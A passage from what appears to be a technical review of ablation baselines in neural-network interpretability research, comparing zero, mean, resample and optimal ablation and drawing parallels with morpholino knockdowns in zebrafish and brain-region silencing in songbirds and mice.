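GPT-2 small is an old model, and zero ablation may be an unusually poor choice for the GPT-2 family. The best evidence comes from *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, which covers seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. The oldest is GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small.

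The researchers used a benchmark of 67 grammatical phenomena, each with 1,000 pairs of one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. For each phenomenon, they used half of the pairs to find the 1% of units (single coordinates of the residual stream after each layer) whose activation magnitudes differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They then ablated these units and measured the drop in accuracy on the other half.

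The researchers ablated the selected units once with zeros and once with a mean, and correlated the two sets of accuracy drops. The correlation was between 0.988 and 0.999 in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral, but 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2 XL. Because the researchers selected the units before ablating anything, the correlation shows whether the two baselines reduce accuracy on the same phenomena, but not whether they would rank the units in the same order.

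The pattern arises because the replacements in zero and mean ablation differ by exactly $\mu$. In the five models with high correlations, $\mu$ was close to zero, so the later layers received almost the same values in both experiments and could hardly respond differently. In GPT-2 XL, $\mu$ was often well away from zero, so the two experiments were different interventions.

How far this applies depends on which mean the researchers used. They describe averaging over all units in all layers, on the last tokens of the grammatical sentences, and setting every selected unit to that one value. Positive and negative values largely cancel in such an average, so it can be near zero even when many individual units have averages far from zero. For those units, ablation with the unit's own mean could still differ a lot from zero ablation.

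*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) shows why the choice of baseline matters, although for weights instead of activations. The researchers damaged a model by setting some of its weights to zero, then repeated the damage using three kinds of average instead of zero. With the average over the whole weight matrix, which was tiny, the median difference in Kullback–Leibler divergence from the zeroed version was 0.008 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or about 2%. More local averages gave larger differences, 0.070 (about 17%) for single rows and 0.190 (about 55%) for single columns.

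Ablations of whole heads in newer models also suggest that the gap between zero and mean ablation can be modest. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports ablations of the five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation. The standard deviations across four random subsamples of the data were 6.8 and 5.9, so the difference is well within the noise.

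Warnings against zero ablation that are based on GPT-2 may thus exaggerate the problem for newer models. The baseline can still matter in those models, even where zero and mean ablation agree, because resample and counterfactual ablation insert another input's deviation from $\mu$. That deviation can give later layers misleading information even when $\mu$ is exactly zero. Checking $\mu$ for the components being studied is easy, and safer than relying on the model's age.

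In the same study, the selected units mattered more than random ones under both baselines, but the margin was much smaller with mean ablation, a difference that a correlation near 1 would not reveal. With zero ablation, removing the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.61 percentage points on average, compared with 1.68 for the same number of random units, a margin of 5.9 points. With mean ablation, the drops were 7.88 and 5.82, a margin of 2.1 points.

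Nearly all of the change came from the random units, and probably from just two models, GPT-2 XL and Gemma, because the two baselines were almost equal in the other five. To raise the seven-model average by 4.1 points, the drops in these two models would have had to rise by a combined 29 points or so. Spoofing is a likely cause. The grand mean is not a typical value for an arbitrary unit, so inserting it into many units at once can do damage unrelated to grammar.

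### The top of the ranking and the rest

Ideally, one would measure how much a ranking depends on the baseline by ablating every component under several baselines and repeating each measurement to rule out noise. Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, did this for flyvis, a neural network model of fruit fly vision. Its wiring follows the connectome, the map of connections between the fly's neurons, and its remaining parameters come from training it to estimate motion in films. It has 604 connection types, each linking one type of cell to another.

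Dhawan removed one connection type at a time by setting its current to each of three baselines: zero, its average during other films, and its value during a contrasting film. Dhawan measured the effect on the model's motion output, repeated the test in ten trained versions of the model and for two behaviours, and listed the twenty most important connections under each baseline.

On average, only 6.6 connections were in all three lists for the first behaviour, and 5.3 for the second. That is far more than the 0.02 or so expected by chance for three random lists of twenty out of 604. But about two thirds or more of a top-twenty list still depended on the baseline. Noise cannot explain the differences, because repeated runs with the same baseline gave the same top twenty every time.

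Changing the reference distribution alone had a smaller effect. When Dhawan computed the average current from the test film itself instead of from other films, about 16 of the top 20 connections stayed the same.

A dominant component may stay at the top of the ranking across baselines even when the order below it changes. *Beyond Importance* divides GPT-2 small into 24 groups of components, two per layer, and measures their importance for recalling facts. The first layer's MLP block ranked first under zero ablation, mean ablation and replacement with activations from a matched input. Li and Janson found a correlation of only 0.590 between zero and counterfactual rankings in the same model, although they used a different task and smaller components.

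The baseline matters more when a researcher is looking for components with weak effects. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests how well ablations find the backup heads in GPT-2 small, which take over on the IOI task when the name movers are missing. The score is the probability that a ranking places a true backup head above another head, so 0.5 is chance. Ablating heads one at a time scored 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampling and 0.753 with means. Accounting for what else the researcher has ablated improved the ranking more than changing the baseline did. It raised the score to between 0.941 and 0.974 with every baseline tested, so the choice of baseline then made little difference.

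### Estimated effects inherit a baseline

Measuring every component separately takes at least one forward pass per component, which is slow in a large model. Researchers therefore often estimate the effects from gradients, which show how the output would respond to a very small change in each activation. In the simplest version, the estimated effect of replacing the output $a(x)$ with the baseline $b$ is

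$$\hat{e} = \big(b - a(x)\big)^{\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

where $L$ is the measure of behaviour, such as the logit difference. The baseline is part of the formula. If $b = 0$, the first factor is $-(\mu + \delta(x))$, and if $b = \mu$, it is $-\delta(x)$. A score computed for zero ablation therefore includes a contribution from $\mu$, which mean ablation leaves in place.

Dhawan measured the effect of this mismatch by comparing such estimates with the actual effects of removing each connection. Scores computed for zero ablation had a rank correlation of 0.126 with the effects of mean ablation. Computing the scores for mean ablation instead raised the correlation to 0.872.

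Part of that failure could be due to the many connections with almost no effect, whose order is largely arbitrary. But when Dhawan looked only at connections in the top hundred of one of the rankings being compared, the correlation was still low for the mismatched scores, at 0.132, and rose to 0.783 for the matched ones.

The mismatched scores were much better at the coarser task of finding important connections. They ranked a connection from the true top twenty above one of the others about 93% of the time, compared with 97% for matched scores. About 10 of their top twenty were in the true top twenty, compared with 13 for matched scores. Mismatched scores are therefore good enough for making a shortlist, but not for estimating effect sizes.

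The baseline can also determine which estimation method looks best. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) compared many methods of ranking a model's components, using the tasks of the *MIB* benchmark. The benchmark keeps the highest-ranked components, replaces the others, and measures how much of the logit difference remains, repeating this with different numbers of components kept. The replacements normally come from a matched input, as in counterfactual ablation.

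Two of the stronger gradient methods are Expected Gradients, which averages gradients at random points between the original and the matched input, and AttnLRP, which changes the rules for computing gradients through a transformer. With counterfactual replacements, their average scores were nearly equal, at 1.31 and 1.32. With zero ablation, the methods that had been strong did worse, and AttnLRP scored higher than Expected Gradients. The best attribution method may therefore depend on the baseline, so a researcher who plans to use zero ablation cannot simply choose the winner of a benchmark that uses a different one.

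### When most of the network is replaced

So far the baseline has mostly replaced the output of one component or a small group. To test whether a circuit is sufficient, researchers ablate everything else and measure the share of the behaviour that remains, called the circuit's faithfulness. The baseline then supplies most of the signals in the network, so it can affect the result far more.

Li and Janson's results fit this. For single components, the median optimal gap was 88.9% of the counterfactual gap. For circuits, optimal ablation gave a much lower gap than counterfactual ablation, even though it removes at least as much information.

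Miller, Chughtai and Saunders had already raised the problem in *Transformer circuit evaluation metrics are not robust* (2024). Dhawan summarises their work as showing that faithfulness scores depend on the type of ablation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), cite the same paper for the point that a good average score can hide failures on individual inputs. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reported that a circuit needs more components to perform well when the rest of the model is set to zero than when it is set to its mean. The size of the circuit found for a task therefore depends partly on the baseline.

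A gentle baseline is not always better, as the fly model shows. Dhawan looked for small sets of connections that could reproduce the model's responses to at least six of eight test films. With all other connections set to zero, a step-by-step search limited to 60 connections failed in all ten models. Adding connections in order of their true individual effects worked only after a median of 320 out of 604 had been added.

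When the other connections were held at their average current during the test film, the same search succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections per set. Only three of these sets contained any path from the model's light receptors to its output, so the other 13 could not have been processing the film, even though they look like tiny circuits. The information about the motion came from the averages. Wang and colleagues had guarded against the same kind of leak by averaging over sentences with three unrelated names.

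Zero ablation can inflate faithfulness in another way. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) tests circuits in Llama models that process low-resource languages, and repeats its mean-ablation tests with zeros. The 3-billion-parameter model kept 69.9% of its accuracy when all heads were zeroed except a comparison set labelled "near-zero". It lost only 5.6% of its accuracy when those heads alone were zeroed, so their high faithfulness did not mean that the model relied on them. According to the paper, the score can reflect redundancy among heads, or the removal of other heads that were interfering with the task.

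### A result that depended on the baseline

Bayat Makou and colleagues asked whether language models use different circuits for common and rare tokens. In their main task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence, such as predicting "D" after "A B C D … A B C". They sorted tokens into four bands by frequency in the training data and added a control condition that mixed frequencies. To find circuits, they used an automated search that removes the connections with the least effect on the output. They ran it three times per condition in each of five models, which had 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and obtained 75 circuits.

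The circuits for different bands contained different connections, which might suggest that each is specialised for its band. To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues ran each circuit on every band, with the rest of the network ablated. Under resampling, circuits had a statistically significant advantage on their own band. The advantage was not significant under mean ablation and disappeared under zero ablation.

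A researcher who had used only resampling could have reported that the circuits were specialised. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that there is no reliable evidence of specialisation, and that the search finds one of many interchangeable sets of connections. Repeated searches within a single band also gave different circuits, which supports their conclusion.

The three results do not prove that the baselines have different effects, because one result can be significant and another not even when the underlying numbers are close. The advantage was also small. In the main analysis, the test could reliably detect only accuracy differences of at least 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model. Such a small advantage, found under one baseline out of three, is weak support for a claim about how a model works.

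The study's positive findings also depended on the baseline. The connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters, but the performance of this shared core collapsed under mean ablation. The core is therefore sufficient only for particular replacements in the rest of the network.

Which connections researchers keep in a circuit could matter even more than the baseline. They often keep all outgoing connections of every component, not just those the search selected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

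### A conclusion that survived, and why

Li and Subramani studied circuits for six tasks, including IOI, addition and multiple-choice science questions, in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. They asked whether a task's circuit is consistent, meaning the same parts recur across examples, and whether it is specific to the task. They examined circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks, and separately circuits of single MLP neurons. They found the parts with two gradient-based methods, EAP-IG and RelP.

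Two of their measures involve ablation. Necessity is the extra accuracy the model loses when they ablate the circuit rather than a random set of components matched in size and type, as a fraction of the intact model's accuracy. The specificity gap is the accuracy lost on a task when they ablate its own circuit, minus the average lost when they ablate the circuits of the other five tasks. They measured both with zero ablation, then again with the mean over counterfactual inputs, computed separately for each position in the text.

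| Circuit | Necessity: zero | Necessity: mean | Specificity gap: zero | Specificity gap: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

Whether the baseline was zero or the mean, ablating another task's circuit of heads and MLP blocks did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own, while neuron circuits were clearly specific to their task. For heads and MLP blocks, the correlation between accuracy losses under zero and mean ablation was 0.97 for both methods. For neurons, it was 0.86 for one method and 0.80 for the other.

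The conclusion held even where the baseline changed the size of the gap. In the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, the specificity gap of the EAP-IG neuron circuits was 19.9 points with zero ablation and 32.2 with mean ablation. Both gaps are far larger than the near-zero gap for heads and MLP blocks.

The correlation of 0.97 is probably weaker evidence that the baselines agree than it appears. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and its EAP-IG circuit for an addition problem contained 23.7 of them on average. A model is unlikely to solve addition with nearly all of its MLP blocks replaced, whatever the replacement. If both baselines bring accuracy close to its lowest level, their results have to be similar. The wings of the *rickets* flies were uninformative in the same way, because they failed to expand in both crosses. The neuron circuits are a more informative test because the baselines can differ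 more in their effects when these circuits are ablated.

Mean ablation also could not have changed the finding about consistency. Li and Subramani measured consistency by counting how often the same parts recurred in the circuits for individual examples, which requires no ablation. Their check does not show whether the baseline affects which parts a circuit contains, because they selected the parts first, using gradients and counterfactual inputs, and varied only the later ablation.

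The choice of components depended heavily on the method. For the same task, the circuits of heads and MLP blocks found by EAP-IG and RelP shared only 23% of the components that appeared in either, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

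## When does the damage come from the intervention and not from the loss?

For the median component of GPT-2 small on the IOI task, zero ablation did nine times as much damage as optimal ablation, so most of the damage from zero ablation did not come from lost information. A researcher who overlooks this will overestimate how much the model relies on the component.

Biologists have long had the same problem. In zebrafish, a reagent that silences one gene can also affect other genes or harm the embryo directly. In songbirds, silencing one brain region impaired song because it disturbed a region downstream. The songbird case is closer to what happens in a neural network.

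### Morpholinos and mutants in zebrafish

A morpholino is a synthetic strand of 23 to 25 bases that binds to matching RNA. It stops the cell from translating the RNA into protein or from splicing it (cutting out the unneeded stretches). Researchers inject morpholinos into embryos at the one-cell stage and call the treated embryos morphants. The gene itself stays intact, so this is a knockdown. Zebrafish researchers relied on morpholinos from the early 2000s, when they had no efficient way to mutate a chosen gene.

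Better gene-editing tools later let researchers compare morphants with mutants. In *Reverse genetic screening reveals poor correlation between morpholino-induced and mutant phenotypes*, Kok, Shin and colleagues (2015) made zebrafish lines with mutations in more than 20 genes. Few of the mutations caused defects in embryos, and mutants for ten genes lacked the defects that earlier papers had reported in morphants. According to *Genotype to Phenotype* (Salanga and Salanga, 2021), six of the mutated genes had seemed necessary for the vessels that grow between the segments of the body, yet all six mutants looked normal.

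Kok and colleagues also compared published morphant defects with the fish of the Sanger Zebrafish Mutation Project, a large collection of mutants. About 80% of the morphant phenotypes did not appear in the mutants. This comparison is the origin of a widely cited figure, which people can easily mistake for the share of morpholino results that are wrong. It is the share without a match in a mutant, and a mismatch can have several causes. Stainier, Raz and colleagues (2017), in *Guidelines for morpholino use in zebrafish*, list four:

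- The morpholino has off-target effects.
- The mother supplied the egg with normal RNA, which a morpholino can block but a mutation in the embryo's own genes leaves intact.
- The mutant allele is a hypomorph.
- Other genes compensate in the mutant but not in the morphant.

Only the first is a fault of the morpholino; in the other three, the morphant shows the gene's function more accurately than the mutant does.

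Kok and colleagues thought maternal RNA and leftover gene function were unlikely to explain the results in their own mutants. But in *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox*, Arana and Sánchez (2024) argue that the mismatch is in general less pronounced than researchers believed, and that maternal products often account for it.

The evidence from single genes is mixed. *Zebrafish nampt-a mutants are viable despite perturbed primitive hematopoiesis* attributes the defects of *nampt-a* morphants to an off-target effect, whereas *Fine-Tuning Amyloid Precursor Protein Expression through Nonsense-Mediated mRNA Decay* rules out such an effect for *appb*. *Insights Gained From Zebrafish Models for the Ciliopathy Joubert Syndrome* compares morphants and mutants for nine genes and finds that morphants tend to have more defects. For a few of these genes, researchers had also bred mutants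 without the mother's supply of the gene product. These fish still lacked several of the extra defects, so maternal products cannot explain why those defects are missing in the mutants. The 80% is best read as a rough upper limit on the share of published morphant phenotypes that were off-target effects, and the true share is probably well below it.

A morpholino can have side effects even when it produces the same phenotype as a knockout. In *Innate Immune Response and Off-Target Mis-splicing Are Common Morpholino-Induced Side Effects*, Gentsch, Spruce and colleagues (2018) studied frog embryos that lacked the function of *Brachyury*, a gene needed to form the rear part of the body. Knockouts and morphants (embryos injected with a morpholino) had nearly identical defects. But of the 17,716 genes whose transcripts were measured, 14.85% had changed levels in morphants and only 3.53% in knockouts.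 A control morpholino, which should have had no effect, changed 1.61%.

Many of the extra changes were part of an immune response, which was stronger for morpholinos rich in the bases G and C. The morpholinos also bound to unrelated transcripts and disrupted their splicing. Lower doses and warmer incubation reduced these side effects without eliminating them. The side effects were not visible in the shape of the embryos.

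### A silenced region and its neighbour

Even when an intervention hits the right target, the damage can spread beyond it. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) silenced brain regions that animals can do without. They first studied rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Injecting muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into motor cortex severely impaired this skill. Yet rats whose motor cortex had been destroyed performed normally when tested several days later. One rat that received both treatments showed the same pattern.

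Stimulating motor cortex with light also disrupted the skill, even though it was too weak to move a resting animal. A wrong signal from a region can therefore disrupt a skill, as a missing signal can.

Otchy and colleagues traced the cause in zebra finches, whose song circuit is better understood. A region called Nif sends excitatory signals to HVC, which is thought to generate the timing of the song. When they silenced Nif with muscimol, the birds sang within about 20 minutes, but their song resembled the babbling of young birds, or of adults without HVC. The same dose placed above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the change in song was not caused by the drug leaking into HVC. But birds with a destroyed Nif sang almost as before when they resumed singing two days after surgery. They could not have relearned the song, because they had not sung in between.

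To see what happened in those two days, Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. They analysed the four birds that lost more than 80% of it. Activity in HVC dropped at once and then recovered over hours. Some of the first songs were badly degraded, but by the second day both the songs and the average pattern of HVC activity were back to normal.

A simulation by Otchy and colleagues suggests how this could work. They modelled HVC as a chain of neurons in which each link sets off the next. Without input from Nif, many neurons failed to reach the threshold for firing, and activity slowed or stopped partway along the chain. Lowering the thresholds restored the activity. After the lesion, real birds' songs also slowed and often broke off early before recovering. Otchy and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same recovery.

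Some disturbances of this input are harmless. In *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, 200-millisecond pulses of light on Nif's terminals in HVC did not measurably change the songs of four birds.

### Steady drive and content

Otchy and colleagues describe the difference with two terms routine in studies of genetic and molecular networks. A region is permissive if its activity is necessary for a behaviour but supplies no essential information. It is instructive if it supplies information or computation that the rest of the system lacks. Nif looks permissive for an adult bird's finished song. The same region can be instructive for something else, as when Nif helps young birds learn their song by passing sounds to HVC.

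Recovery alone does not prove that a region is permissive, because other circuits may have taken over the work of an instructive region (Slonina, Poole and Bizley, 2022, *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*). Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025) devised a test for this in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* and applied it to the primary visual cortex of mice that had to detect faint patterns.

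Quintana and colleagues first silenced the region on a third of trials, which severely impaired detection. They then silenced it for whole sessions, and the mice largely recovered by the first full day. When they returned to silencing it on a third of trials, the deficit came back. The mice should have coped if the region had only supplied drive and the rest of the brain had adjusted to doing without it. They conclude that the region is instructive, and that mice can fall back on other circuits when it stays silent.

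This distinction helps interpret zero and mean ablation. A component's average output $\mu$ is like a steady drive, and the deviation from it, $\delta(x)$, carries the content. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Keeping the drive does for a network roughly what two days of adjustment did for HVC.

| Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| harmful | harmless | the component's role looks permissive |
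| harmful | harmful | the role may be instructive, but the mean may itself be a disruptive value |
| harmless | harmless | no role is visible, or other components stand in |
| harmless | harmful | the mean is probably a misleading value |

In the earlier toy example with outputs of 9 and 11, the readout returns 30 for any value below 8. Zero ablation therefore produces errors of 21 and 19, an average squared error of 401, compared with 1 for mean ablation. Losing the drive, the average output of 10, accounts for 400 of the 401. Olsson and colleagues warned about this risk for neurons that rely on a head's average output.

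A network's weights stay fixed, so it cannot recover the way HVC did. Every ablation is like the first hour after the injection, no matter how many inputs the researcher runs. But the researcher can supply the missing drive exactly, which is hard to do in a brain.

This reading has two limits. First, $\mu$ can itself carry content that all the reference inputs share. Second, a constant average may be a poor substitute for an input that varies. In the simulation of HVC, the input from Nif changes over time, and a constant input of the same average strength might not keep the chain going.

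Silencing a brain region can cause a similar spoofing problem. Slonina and colleagues note that some activity usually survives in a silenced region. This activity may look normal enough for other regions to process it as valid input, even though it no longer reflects what the animal hears.

### Why mixtures of natural activations can be unnatural

HVC failed because its input was outside the range in which HVC works. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) ask how often interventions on neural networks similarly push activations outside the region that natural activations occupy. They call such activations divergent.

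One might expect to avoid this by inserting only values that the network produces itself. Grant and colleagues prove that this is not enough. In their simplest case, an activation has two coordinates, and the natural activations fill a disc with centre $c$ and radius $r$. Take two natural activations, $c + u$ and $c + v$, and combine the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other:

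$$\hat{h} = (c_1 + u_1,\; c_2 + v_2), \qquad \lVert \hat{h} - c \rVert = \sqrt{u_1^2 + v_2^2}$$

If $u = (r, 0)$ and $v = (0, r)$, both originals lie on the edge of the disc, but the combination lies $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, about 41% farther out than the edge.

Most combinations are less extreme. If the natural activations fill the disc evenly, about 9% of random pairs give a point outside it. With enough samples, swapping coordinates will eventually produce a divergent activation for a region of any shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes, where any value of one coordinate can occur with any value of the others.

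Grant and colleagues then measured divergence for three common methods:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations of two classes of input, to turn one class into the other.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds an activation from a small number of features. Researchers put the rebuilt version in place of the original.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which directions in activation space carry a variable, then swaps the values along those directions between two inputs. Grant and colleagues tested a variant called Boundless DAS.

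All three methods produced activations that were further from natural activations than two samples of natural activations were from each other. Grant and colleagues stress that this does not make the methods invalid. Whether the divergence matters depends on how it affects the later layers.

### Harmless divergence and hidden pathways

Suppose that the next layer multiplies the activation $h$ by a matrix $W$, and the intervention adds a vector $v$ for which $Wv = 0$. Then

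$$W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh$$

and nothing downstream changes, however large $v$ is. Grant and colleagues call such divergence harmless. They extend the idea to any change that leaves the behaviour of all later layers the same. For example, if later layers use only the sign of a value, its size can be unnatural without any effect.

They call divergence pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects behaviour after the intervention. They built a small example with three units whose activations add up to a score, where a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural inputs, and they use mean-difference patching to try to turn the B inputs into A.

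| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| either B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| first B, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| second B, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patched inputs count as A, so the experiment looks like a success. The second input's score comes from unit 1, as it does for a natural A. But the first input's score comes entirely from unit 3, which no natural input activates.

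A hidden pathway may also have no visible effect until the context changes. In an extended version of the example, the final layer also receives a context value, and a high value leads to a third class, C. After the patch, the network classifies the first B input as A when the context value is below 0.75 and as C when it is above. Without the patch, no context value below 1 leads to C. An experimenter who tested only low values would miss the switch to C.

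In 2023, Makelov and colleagues described a related case involving two directions in activation space. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output if it varied, but it never does. If two inputs differ by $d$ along the first direction, and a researcher patches along a direction halfway between the two, the patch moves the activation by $d/2$ along the dormant direction. A difference that had no effect on the output thus activates a dormant pathway, and the researcher may conclude that the patched direction carries the variable. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) reports that Wu and colleagues disputed how often this happens in practice.

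### Planting pathways to test the detectors

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which interventions work through a hidden pathway, so Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used two tasks. In one, the model chooses "is" or "are" after a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, the gender task, it chooses "he" or "she" after "The king from Paris said that".

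The basic planted unit computes

$$a(x) = \max\big(0,\; u^{\top}\tilde{x} - b\big)$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the input to an MLP block at the last position and $u$ is a fixed direction. Liu and Chen set the threshold $b$ slightly above the largest value of $u^{\top}\tilde{x}$ on any of the test prompts. The unit is therefore silent on all of them, and the model answers as before. If an intervention pushes the activation past the threshold, the unit fires and shifts the answer.

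They planted 24 such units at a time, in four versions. In the first, the units were new. In the second, they drove one existing neuron, and in the third, they drove 64. The fourth spread the signal over 128 neurons and kept each within its natural range, so that only the combination was unusual.

Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off, so they could label every intervention. They counted an intervention as a wrong-mechanism success if it produced the intended answer but the answer flipped once the pathways were off. They ran about 1.4 million interventions, including full patches, mean-difference patching and DAS.

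Two standard measures of how far an altered activation lies from natural ones did not reliably identify interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen scored such measures by the probability that a wrong-mechanism success ranks above a genuine one, where 0.5 is chance. The two distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the gender task and never above 0.62 on either task.

A score below chance means the wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that small, ordinary-looking changes could alter the answer through the planted pathways, while the model's own mechanism often needed a larger change. Distance also cannot separate harmless from pernicious divergence. In a small synthetic network, a distance threshold that caught 90% of the pernicious cases also flagged at least 93% of the harmless ones.

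Choosing a baseline close to natural activations may lower the risk of divergence in general, but it does not show that the network is using its normal mechanism.

### Clamping the later layers

Liu and Chen had more success looking downstream. For each later MLP neuron, they recorded the range of its activations in natural runs that gave the same answer as the intervention. They then repeated the intervention while clamping each neuron to that range, and measured how much of the logit difference disappeared:

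$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; \operatorname{sign}(\mathrm{LD})\,(\mathrm{LD} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{clamped}})\big)}{\operatorname{median}_x\, |\mathrm{LD}(x)|}$$

LD is the logit difference after the intervention, and HPC is the hidden-pathway contribution. An HPC of 1 means that unusual activity contributed an amount to the decision equal to the model's typical margin on natural inputs. Harmless divergence gives an HPC of 0 because it changes nothing downstream.

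When the planted pathway pushed single neurons out of their natural range, this test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 at identifying wrong-mechanism successes. The scores are high partly because Liu and Chen defined a wrong-mechanism success in nearly the same terms as the test. A new unit that is silent on natural inputs has a natural range of exactly 0, so clamping switches it off.

The version with 128 neurons is the harder test, and clamping scored only 0.39 to 0.70 on it for the three larger models. Moving the later activations towards similar natural ones before clamping raised the score to between 0.73 and 0.85 in most cases, but the score stayed near chance on the gender task for GPT-2 small (0.57) and Qwen (0.48). None of the methods tested reliably finds unusual combinations of normal values.

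### How often it happens in unmodified models

Liu and Chen then applied the clamping test to the original models, with nothing planted. At most 0.8% of successful interventions had an HPC above 1 in any model and task when they used full patches, mean-difference patching or ordinary DAS. The share was zero in Qwen.

They also tried to provoke failures by barring DAS from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. In Pythia-6.9B, they excluded only one main direction of variation and the direction that ordinary DAS found, and none of the 2,232 successes had an HPC above 1. The real signal probably extended beyond the excluded directions.

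Qwen was the exception. On the "is" or "are" task, restricted DAS had 154 successes with one main direction excluded, and 49 of them (32%) exceeded 1. All the suspicious cases occurred at the last token and involved normally active neurons that had gone outside their usual range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because no one knows the true mechanism and clamping can itself cause compensation in later layers.

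The low rates cover only the cases the test can detect. In the models with planted pathways, the test caught 80% to 94% of the successes that came from the wrong mechanism when single neurons left their range, but at most 2.6% when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unusual. Hidden pathways that respond to such combinations could be common in ordinary models without appearing in these results.

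Searching for the best intervention is riskier than using a fixed one. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with easily visible planted pathways, 81% to 100% of its successes on the gender task relied mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2 small, a penalty on unusual downstream activity cut that share to under 5%. Optimal ablation also searches for a replacement by gradient descent, and Li and Janson had acknowledged that the fitted constant might activate an unused mechanism. The risk is probably smaller than for DAS, because the constant is the same for every input and so carries no information about which answer to give on each one.

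### From patching to plain ablation

Neither study tested zero or mean ablation, so applying their results to ablation requires an argument. The argument is short for resample and counterfactual ablation because both perform the operation in Grant and colleagues' proof, which combines one component's output on another input with the other components' outputs on the original input.

For a constant baseline $k$, we can return to the disc. Replacing the first coordinate of $c + v$ with $k$ gives a point whose distance from the centre is

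$$\sqrt{(k - c_1)^2 + v_2^2}$$

If natural activations are spread evenly around the centre, mean ablation sets $k = c_1$. The distance is then $|v_2|$, which is never more than $r$, so the point stays inside. Zero ablation sets $k = 0$, and the point always falls outside if $|c_1| > r$. This matches the earlier finding that the two baselines differ most when $\mu$ is far from zero.

Mean ablation is safe in this example because the natural activations form a disc. If the two coordinates rose and fell together, the activations would form a narrow diagonal band, and setting one coordinate to its mean while the other was near its maximum would give a point well outside the band. Real activations are probably more like the band, since Li and Janson point out that the other neurons in a layer nearly determine any one neuron's value. Divergence should therefore be common under every standard baseline.

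It is harder to say how much of an ablation's damage a hidden pathway causes. Liu and Chen counted interventions that produced a chosen answer, so their count excludes cases where the answer only got worse, which is the usual result of an ablation. In an ablation, a hidden pathway could add to the damage, or conceal it by restoring the right answer. Liu and Chen's full patches are also milder in one respect, since they replace the whole residual stream at one position with a natural vector instead of mixing parts of two.

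The low rates are compatible with the large excess damage that Li and Janson measured, because misleading information can do harm through the pathways a model normally uses. If a name mover's output is replaced with its output from a sentence about Alice, the later layers can raise the score of "Alice" without a dormant unit.

### Is this an off-target effect?

In both fields, the intervention has effects that the loss of the target would not explain. A morpholino has off-target effects when it also binds to an unintended transcript, whereas an ablation directly changes only the output that the researcher chose. Any further damage has to pass through the connections that carry this output to the rest of the network.

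The finch is therefore the better comparison. Muscimol acted where Otchy and colleagues intended, and the harm reached HVC through Nif's normal connections. Their title also calls this an off-target effect, which shows how broadly biologists use the term. Researchers are more likely to hit a true second target when they edit weights. For example, the 64-by-64 blocks that Hu and colleagues set to zero can each contain weights of many neurons.

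This difference affects where to look for the damage. Gentsch and colleagues had to measure transcripts across the whole genome, because a morpholino can bind wherever the sequence is similar enough to its target. In a network, researchers can start at the ablated component and follow its output downstream.

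## Which controls separate loss of function from side effects?

To check directly whether a knockdown reagent causes a defect by silencing its target, geneticists give the reagent to a cell or animal that already lacks the target gene. The reagent has nothing to silence, so any defect it still causes is a side effect. Stainier and colleagues consider this the most definitive evidence that a morpholino is specific. Interpretability researchers can run the same test, but they learn much less from it, so they depend more on other controls.

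### Knockdowns in mutants that lack the gene

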